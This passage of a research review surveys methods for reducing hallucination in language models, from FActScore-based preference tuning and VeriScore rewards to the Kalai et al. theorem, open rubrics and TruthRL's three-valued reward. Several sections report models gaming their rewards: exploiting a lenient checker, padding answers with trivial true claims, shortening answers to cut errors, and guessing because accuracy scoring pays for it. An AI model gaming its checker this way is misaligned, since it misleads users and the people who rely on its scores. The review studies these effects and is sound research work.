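The reference-based version's claim error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. But Llama-2-chat is a general assistant, while the new model was trained on these two tasks. The supervised model is a fairer comparison because it had the same kind of training data. In biographies, the reference-based version made fewer than half as many false claims as the supervised model and five more true ones. The reference-free version made fewer true claims than the supervised model on both tasks, so some of its improvement came from making fewer claims.

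When Tian and colleagues applied the reference-based method to Llama-2-chat, false claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, and the number of true claims did not drop. On medical questions, false claims fell only from 5.5 to 5.3.

### Why ordinary preference tuning added false claims

Training a chatbot to be helpful can undo gains in accuracy. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. After supervised fine-tuning, the model judged how well its own answers followed instructions, and the team ran DPO on the resulting pairs. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new model's answers 73% of the time, but its answers to general instructions were 64% longer and its biographies 22% longer. The average biography had 3.5 more true claims and 8.2 more false ones.

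Lin and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favors long, detailed answers and combines all qualities of an answer into a single score, which gives accuracy little weight. A model asked for more detail about an obscure person soon runs out of facts it knows. The harm was less clear on two other sets of factual questions. The number of false claims rose on both, but on one of them the number of true claims rose faster, so the error rate fell slightly.

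An automated fact checker can safely rank answers a model might already give, but training the model to imitate better-informed answers teaches it to make things up. In a pilot with a 7-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues gave a copy of the model access to retrieved documents, which raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then ran DPO with these biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers. Without documents, the trained model scored 23.5%. When both answers in each pair came from the unaided model and FActScore ranked them, the trained model scored 41.6%. Gekhman and colleagues found the same danger in supervised fine-tuning on unknown facts.

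FLAME applies this to general instructions:

1. The model sorts instructions into those that call for facts, such as a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon.
2. For supervised fine-tuning, people's answers serve as examples for the second group, and the base model's own answers for the first.
3. For DPO, the usual helpfulness pairs stay in. For factual instructions the team adds pairs made of the answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims, and drops a pair if the two differ much in helpfulness.

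| Training | Preferred over ordinary DPO | Biographies: true / false claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% |
| DPO on fact checks only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% |

FLAME produced biographies with 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more true ones, on average, than ordinary DPO, without reducing helpfulness. It also improved factual accuracy on the other two sets of questions. More than half of the claims in its biographies were still unsupported, a modest result next to the 58% reduction in errors that Tian's team got from training on biographies alone.

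### Checking answers during training

DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, which goes out of date as the model changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a checker scores each one. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta applied this method to models that reason before answering. On six sets of prompts for long answers, one such model, DeepSeek-R1, had a claim error rate of 55.3%, compared with 45.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart that does not reason at length.

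The obstacle was speed. Their checker, VeriScore, looks up each claim with Google Search and took about two minutes per answer. By running the steps in parallel they got it below five seconds. The reward was

*R* = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ · *B*

where *F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the number of all claims, and *B* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 that beats the original earns 0.73 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.87 when λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1. Malformed answers earn −1.

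The relevance term is meant to stop the model from filling answers with correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version without the term replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were hard to find, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how each term affected an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with GPT-4o judging which answers were better.

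| Reward | Claim error rate | True claims | False claims | Preferred over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 30.3% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 25.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 31.9% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 32.9% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 33.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

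The model trained for accuracy and detail did best on the factual measures, but GPT-4o ranked its answers lowest because they were padded with general truths. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their main model for accuracy and relevance, not detail. Their headline result comes from that model, whose error rate fell by 23.1 points while it made 23% more true claims. DPO on the same checker's scores reached nearly the same error rate, 32.2%, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

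### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (October 2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a much simpler score. A program retrieves passages from web pages collected in advance for the prompt, and a language model compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise. A model can't raise this score by adding harmless true statements around an error. The check was also two to four times as fast as VeriScore because it needs only one reading per answer.

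They tested the all-or-nothing reward on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Averaged over biographies and a second set of long answers, the claim error rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a VeriScore reward and 53.4% for DPO. The two online rewards differed more in their effect on general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges helpfulness, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. That VeriScore reward left out the relevance term that the Meta team had found necessary, so the comparison is not evidence against their full method.

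The same training taught the model to abstain on short questions. PopQA asks for facts about people, places and works, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The correct shares and earlier abstention shares in the table are calculated from the published shares of wrong answers and the accuracy on attempted questions.

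| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% | −51 → −9 |
| GPQA | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% | −1 → 16 |

Relative to its level before training, accuracy fell by about 12% on PopQA and 9% on GPQA. The model avoided roughly 18 wrong answers for each correct answer it gave up on PopQA, and nearly five on GPQA. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels had avoided between one and five wrong answers for each correct one lost, though with other models and questions. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so the training had not removed the model's knowledge.

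This result depends on carefully setting the penalty for drifting from the original model. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer, and a model that always abstained would get the full reward. Only the drift penalty discourages this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set it too low in one test, the model collapsed into short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. Later methods score abstentions between right and wrong answers.

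### Scoring well by saying less

Any score based on the share of true claims gives a model an incentive to take this shortcut. The incentive is stronger when the score is all-or-nothing, because a shorter answer is more likely to be free of errors even when its claims are no more reliable.

After the all-or-nothing training, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly cut errors. These counts do not show whether an answer includes the true claims a reader needs.

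Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested that directly. For each question, language models wrote a checklist of points a good answer should cover. The team then trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several rewards. Their all-or-nothing reward was stricter than the one Chen and Asai's team used, because a sentence failed if it lacked support, even if nothing contradicted it. Each cell gives the result for Qwen, then for Llama.

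| Reward | Answers with every claim supported | Coverage of checklist (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4%, 20.6% | 0.46, 0.36 | 16.0, 19.4 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2%, 51.2% | 0.33, 0.16 | 11.7, 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 9.7%, 14.9% | 0.55, 0.53 | 36.0, 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3%, 38.2% | 0.50, 0.46 | 24.9, 17.8 |

The objection holds here. Strict support rewards roughly doubled the share of clean answers, but the answers left out much of what the questions called for, and the rewards made both models worse at creative writing. Adding the checklist restored coverage but reversed much of the accuracy gain, especially for Qwen.

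In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retested the VeriScore and all-or-nothing rewards with a score that combines the share of supported claims with their number, up to a target. On Qwen3-8B, the model behind the October 2025 results, the average score over five sets of prompts barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and to 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. For some models, then, a loss of detail offsets nearly all of the benefit of the lower error rate. Luo's team raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1 by training it to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps.

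Models can also lower their error rate by padding answers with trivial true claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose reward counters this by giving more weight to more substantive claims.

### Errors by the checker

An automated checker can be accurate on average but unreliable on single claims. In Min and colleagues' tests, one checker estimated ChatGPT's FActScore at 58.7%, close to the 58.3% found by people, because its mistakes in each direction canceled out. Another was better at identifying individual unsupported claims but estimated the score at 65.1% because it tended to accept false ones. The first is better for measuring a model. In training, random mistakes partly average out over thousands of comparisons, but a model can learn to exploit a checker's consistent tendency to accept false claims.

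Wikipedia has gaps too. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. A model trained with Wikipedia as the fact-checking source would learn to leave out such facts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* avoids this by penalizing only claims that contradict the retrieved pages. However, an invented memoir or award may contradict nothing on those pages, in which case the answer would still earn full reward.

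Tian's team had people check biographies and medical answers against the relevant Wikipedia article and count the errors. For the smaller first-generation Llama model, they found that the claim error rate on biographies fell from 41.8% to 15.4% after reference-based training. FActScore measured a fall from 33.1% to 7.9%. The human counts therefore confirmed the improvement, but the remaining error rate was about twice FActScore's figure. On medical answers, the human-counted error rate fell from 33.8% to 16.2%. These results are the best evidence that the method reduces false claims rather than only improving the checker's scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human check because of the cost, and used a different version of VeriScore for the final test.

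Longer training against a weak checker is riskier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two checkers that graded medical and science answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of judgments, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. In training with GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. The gap was smaller with GPT-OSS-120B, but models still gained some credit during training for criteria the panel considered unmet.

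### Subjects other than biographies

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist of specific, checkable statements and because Wikipedia covers people well. They acknowledge that the method does not suit debatable or nuanced claims. In a small trial on ten summaries of research papers, ChatGPT scored 73.6% with the automated checker and 66.2% with human checkers.

Training on biographies alone does not carry over well to other tasks. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), a study of Llama 3 8B, found that training on preference pairs built from biographies improved the model's biographies under nearly every algorithm tested. But nearly all the algorithms did poorly on open-ended questions, questions with false premises, and short questions about particular people or things.

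Broader training data helps. The Meta team trained on about 7,000 varied factual questions, and its model's claim error rate fell by at least 19 points on each of six sets of test prompts, only one of which consists of biographies. But the prompts in all six sets call for facts that can be checked with a web search. None of these experiments shows that the method works for a legal argument or a contested historical judgment, where splitting the answer into claims and looking each one up would miss the point in dispute.

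The training also does not supply missing knowledge. When Wang and colleagues had their models write biographies without documents, almost every answer contained unsupported claims, whichever reward they had used in training.

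## Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, 2025 to 2026

Hallucination did not fall steadily while researchers developed these methods. In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Their system card shows that both hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people (OpenAI, 2025). The card also reports results for SimpleQA.

| Model | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: wrong | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong |
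|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI gives no formula for its "hallucination rate", but the data is consistent with it being the share of all questions answered wrongly, since this rate and accuracy never add up to more than 100%. On that reading, o1 abstained on 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 on only 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. It therefore had higher accuracy than o1 but a lower net score (correct minus wrong answers), 26 compared with 31.

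OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true claims and more false ones. It had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less, but wrote that more research was needed to find the cause of the results. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. SimpleQA is public, however, and o3 also abstained less than o1 on it, giving 2 more correct answers and 7 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

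### Abstention after reasoning training

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, such as math and programming. A program rewards the model when its final answer passes a check, and "I don't know" fails that check just as a wrong answer does. Two studies from 2025 measured how reasoning training affects abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not state the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. A small Llama model graded the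 responses, and its grades matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Two of the models were reasoning versions of ordinary chat models, and Kirichenko and colleagues compared each with its original. Abstention on unanswerable questions dropped by 24% on average in the reasoning versions. It dropped even in math and science, where they solved more of the answerable problems. The reasoning versions often made up the missing information and calculated an answer from it. When the researchers let one of these models reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of math problems and fell on another.

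The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to use it to abstain.

Both reasoning versions had learned by imitating a larger model's written reasoning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. Tülu 3 gives better evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of question, though not on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention.

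Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement finetuning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems. A correct answer scored 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal scored 0. A model with probability *q* of being right therefore averages *q* points by answering and 0 by refusing, so refusing never scores higher on average. After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

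They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with versions that had no answer, for instance because a necessary condition was missing, and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on these. After this training, the same model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Compared with ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school math and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems, but stayed at 72% on a third set. The smallest model barely changed until about 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

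The tests do not establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. All the answerable test questions were math problems, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well. The reward also still gave models no credit for refusing valid problems that were too hard for them. It trained them to spot defective problems, which is a different skill from admitting that they cannot solve a valid one.

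### From recognizing falsehoods to writing them

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang offered a more general explanation in a September 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining gives models a tendency to make up facts, and that accuracy scoring then discourages developers from removing it.

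The first part of the argument relates writing true statements to recognizing them. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible false ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| standing for the number of texts in each. Imagine a test in which half of the examples come from the training distribution, which contains only valid text, and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can take this test if one labels a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "false" otherwise. The theorem is

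*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

- *g* is the share of the model's generated texts that are false.
- *m* is the share of test examples that it labels wrongly.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all the texts above the threshold with the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of labeling mistake. If the model gives a false text a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|, that text adds 1/(2|*E*|) to *m*, because it is one of |*E*| equally likely texts in half of the test. The model's probability of generating the text is more than twice that amount.

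The other mistake is to rate a valid text below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they take up only a little of that total, and false texts must take up the rest.

To see how the formula works, suppose the only possible texts are 365 statements of a certain person's birthday, one true and 364 false, and the training data never mentioned it. The model therefore gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so all 365 statements get the label "false", which is wrong only for the true half of the test. So *m* is 50%, and δ is zero because no text is above the threshold. The bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model states a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

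If "I don't know" also counts as a valid text and the model always says it, the model never hallucinates, although *m* is still 50%. This is consistent with the formula because δ is now 1. The model puts all its probability on a response that never appears in the training distribution, which always states the date. The theorem therefore restricts calibrated models, but a model that abstains more than its training text does can make no errors.

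Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces calibrated models. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce its loss, so training would tend to remove the gap. This form of calibration is weaker than confidence that matches accuracy at every level, and a model that gave every possible text the same probability would satisfy it.

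The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, a favorable condition for the model, since real text contains many. The bound is weak unless false texts far outnumber valid ones. For a yes-or-no question, |*V*| / |*E*| is 1 and the bound is useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice. When they extend the theorem to prompts, they assume that users' prompts resemble those in the training data. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic but expect even more errors when the prompts differ.

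### Facts that appear only once

To find out how many errors to expect, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict. Let *s* be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*, the total number of training examples. For birthdays, their result is that with a probability of at least 99%,

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

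If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The formula's correction terms lower the guaranteed minimum more for smaller datasets, to about 19% with a billion examples, about 8% with a million, and zero with ten thousand.

The result uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a collection of obituaries appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further obituaries will probably be new. A model cannot know these new birthdays, but a calibrated model still states dates for such people about as often as the training text does. Its errors are therefore about people missing from the training data, and the facts that appear once serve only to estimate how many such people there are.

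The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that the bound is nearly exact by describing a model that comes close to it. The model memorizes every birthday in its training data. For anyone else, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. It is calibrated, and its share of false answers is at most about *s*. The construction also shows why adding some "I don't know" responses to the pretraining data would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to use them only as often as they appear in the text.

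The result fits the observation that models rarely make mistakes about countries' capitals, which appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in that data.

But it does not explain invented citations, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They attribute some counting errors to the same cause. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it reads text in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted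 one, so reasoning removes some errors even if it makes models abstain less often.

### The correctness threshold

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to abstain on everything it does not know. The second part of the argument is that the usual tests give developers a reason not to do this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns zero, even a random guess at someone's birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses will on average score one point more than a model that abstains, while making 364 more errors.

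Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, math and programming, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, an unhelpful response should score 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors should score 5 or 6, so an invented answer can still score higher than an abstention. Tests designed to measure hallucination exist, but developers pay them less attention.

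The remedy, long used in school exams, is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining when *q* is above the correctness threshold *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

The table applies it to the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues tested. The last two columns give the average score for answering.

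| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Score if 60% likely to be right | Score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer under the first three penalties and abstain under the last. A test can have the same effect without negative scores by giving *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

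Earlier hallucination tests penalized wrong answers, but most did not mention the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it, which they call an open rubric, and adding such penalties to mainstream benchmarks. Students taking some exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have likewise been told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. A hidden penalty favors models that abstain often if it is high and models that rarely abstain if it is low. If the question includes the penalty, the same model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers.

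### Telling models the penalty

The comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini shows how much the instructions matter. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone, then with an instruction to make their best guess because wrong answers carried no penalty.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
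| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was only slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so nearly all of its advantage came from abstaining. The last row also gives an estimate of how much GPT-5-mini over-abstains. By abstaining on the plain questions, it missed about 6 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones.

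In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a simple method of reducing hallucination look worthwhile. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they agree, the first answer stands. If they disagree, the model abstains.

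When the rubric had no penalty and included an instruction to guess, the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The table gives average scores per question, first without the method and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Score at *L* = 1, no rubric stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at *L* = 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
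| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the method. But the first two columns together imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, so it avoided about four errors for each correct answer it lost. With the rubric stated, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too.

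The second column separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of announcing it. The method already improved every model's score when the test subtracted points without telling the model. Announcing the penalty mainly helped models not using the method, especially Grok 4, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22. For GPT-5 with the method, the announcement added only 0.02. So a hidden penalty would have been enough to make the method attractive. Fairness is the stronger reason to announce the penalty, because a model cannot be expected to match an unstated threshold.

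The accuracy gains in the third column come from choosing between two answers, not from abstention. Comparing answers requires three calls to the model instead of one, and it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes in both answers.

All four models were still overconfident. Without the method, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the instructions had set the threshold at 75%. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. An open rubric can measure this overconfidence, but correcting it requires further training.

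### From benchmarks to everyday use

Public benchmarks are not the rewards that developers use in training. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but argue that they have an indirect influence because developers choose data, methods and finished models with benchmark scores in mind. This is plausible, but they give no example of a company rejecting a more honest model because it scored lower. The evidence is better when correctness is itself the training reward, as in experiments by Shi and colleagues. OpenAI has not said whether such a reward caused o3's extra errors.

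Benchmarks may slow such changes, but developers can still train models to abstain. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on more than half of SimpleQA, while the main leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining. Several teams have since built the correctness threshold into the training reward.

Users may prefer a model that always answers. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* asks what would happen if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of queries, and calls that figure conservative. But the theorem does not give such a figure. The 20% in the birthday example is hypothetical, and it describes facts in the training data, whereas people ask mostly about things that many sources mention. SimpleQA also exaggerates the problem, because Wei and colleagues deliberately collected questions that were difficult for GPT-4. Still, Hosking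 and colleagues found in 2023 that people who rate answers penalize refusals more than factual errors, so a company that makes its chatbot more cautious takes a commercial risk.

Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot a question states a penalty for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and note that a test without a stated rubric is closer to real use. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which does not determine a threshold. A business that builds a medical or legal service could state a threshold in its standing instructions to the model. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, without greatly increasing unnecessary refusals. In an ordinary conversation, the model would have to judge from the question how much an error matters, which the open-rubric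 experiment did not test.

The theorem applies to pretrained models, but people use models after fine-tuning, which often disturbs calibration, as it did in GPT-4. When the miscalibration term δ is large, the bound no longer guarantees any errors. The theorem explains where fabricated details first come from, but it can't be used to predict how many a finished chatbot will produce. The explanation of why they persist rests on the argument about incentives. Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises expected test scores, but it is unproven that this incentive explains what companies do.

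Some errors have little to do with guessing. *Paper close reading*, a critique of the preprint, describes a chatbot that solves *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0 correctly until the last line, then moves a 1 to the other side without changing its sign. The critic regards this as faulty reasoning rather than a failure to admit uncertainty. Penalties would help only if the model had some indication that the last step might be wrong. The theorem covers such errors, since it applies to any division of texts into valid and false, but the advice to abstain is less useful for them than for questions about an unknown birthday.

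### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues wrote that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that looks up questions such as the chemical symbol for gold in a fixed list of answers, uses a calculator for problems such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on this work, Vempala said that fine-tuning could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Some readers nevertheless took the preprint as support for the view, held by several researchers and journalists, that language models will always hallucinate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported that, according to OpenAI, models will always hallucinate because they learn to predict the next word.

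The two sides partly address different questions. Some real questions have no available answer, so no model can answer everything correctly, however large it is or well it searches. A model that must always answer will therefore sometimes be wrong, but the program with the fixed list proves that a model allowed to abstain can avoid errors.

However, that program avoids errors by being almost useless. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, showing that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond repeating its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Zero hallucination is therefore possible, but a model with broad abilities may have to give up many correct answers to achieve it.

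Knowing more does not necessarily make it easier for a model to tell when to decline a question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to hallucinate more because small models know less. But GPT-5-mini, which knew little more than o4-mini about SimpleQA's questions, gave about a quarter as many wrong answers when it was not told to guess.

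## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention, 2025 to 2026

The penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests can also be used in training rewards. If a wrong answer loses points and an abstention does not, reinforcement learning should teach a model to abstain when its answer would probably be wrong, without anyone labeling in advance which questions it can answer. Most experiments with such rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on math.

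### How GRPO ranks an abstention

In GRPO the model answers each training question several times, and a grader gives every answer in the group a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the change is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. As with InstructGPT, a penalty discourages drift from the original model. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, needs an additional network to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead.

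Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The average of these rewards, times 100, is the net score, and the correctness threshold is 50%. They compared this with a binary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose a model answers a question four times, and one answer is correct, one is an abstention and two are wrong:

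| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong (each) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The binary reward makes the abstention less probable, as it does the errors. The three-valued reward gives the abstention a higher score than the errors and a lower one than the correct answer. The abstention's advantage is positive here because wrong answers outnumber correct ones. With two correct answers and one wrong one, it would be −0.30. The model therefore learns to abstain more on questions it mostly gets wrong and less on those it mostly gets right.

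If the group has one abstention, three errors and no correct answer, the binary reward gives all four responses −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, the average is −0.75, the abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 and each error gets −0.58. These advantages would be the same if the abstention earned any other reward above −1, even −0.9 instead of 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards.

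### TruthRL's results

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, both with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, averaged over the four sets. The "I don't know" labels are a version of *R-Tuning*, the supervised method, in which a question counts as unknown if the model fails it in all 256 attempts.

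| Model | Prompt only | "I don't know" labels | Binary reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
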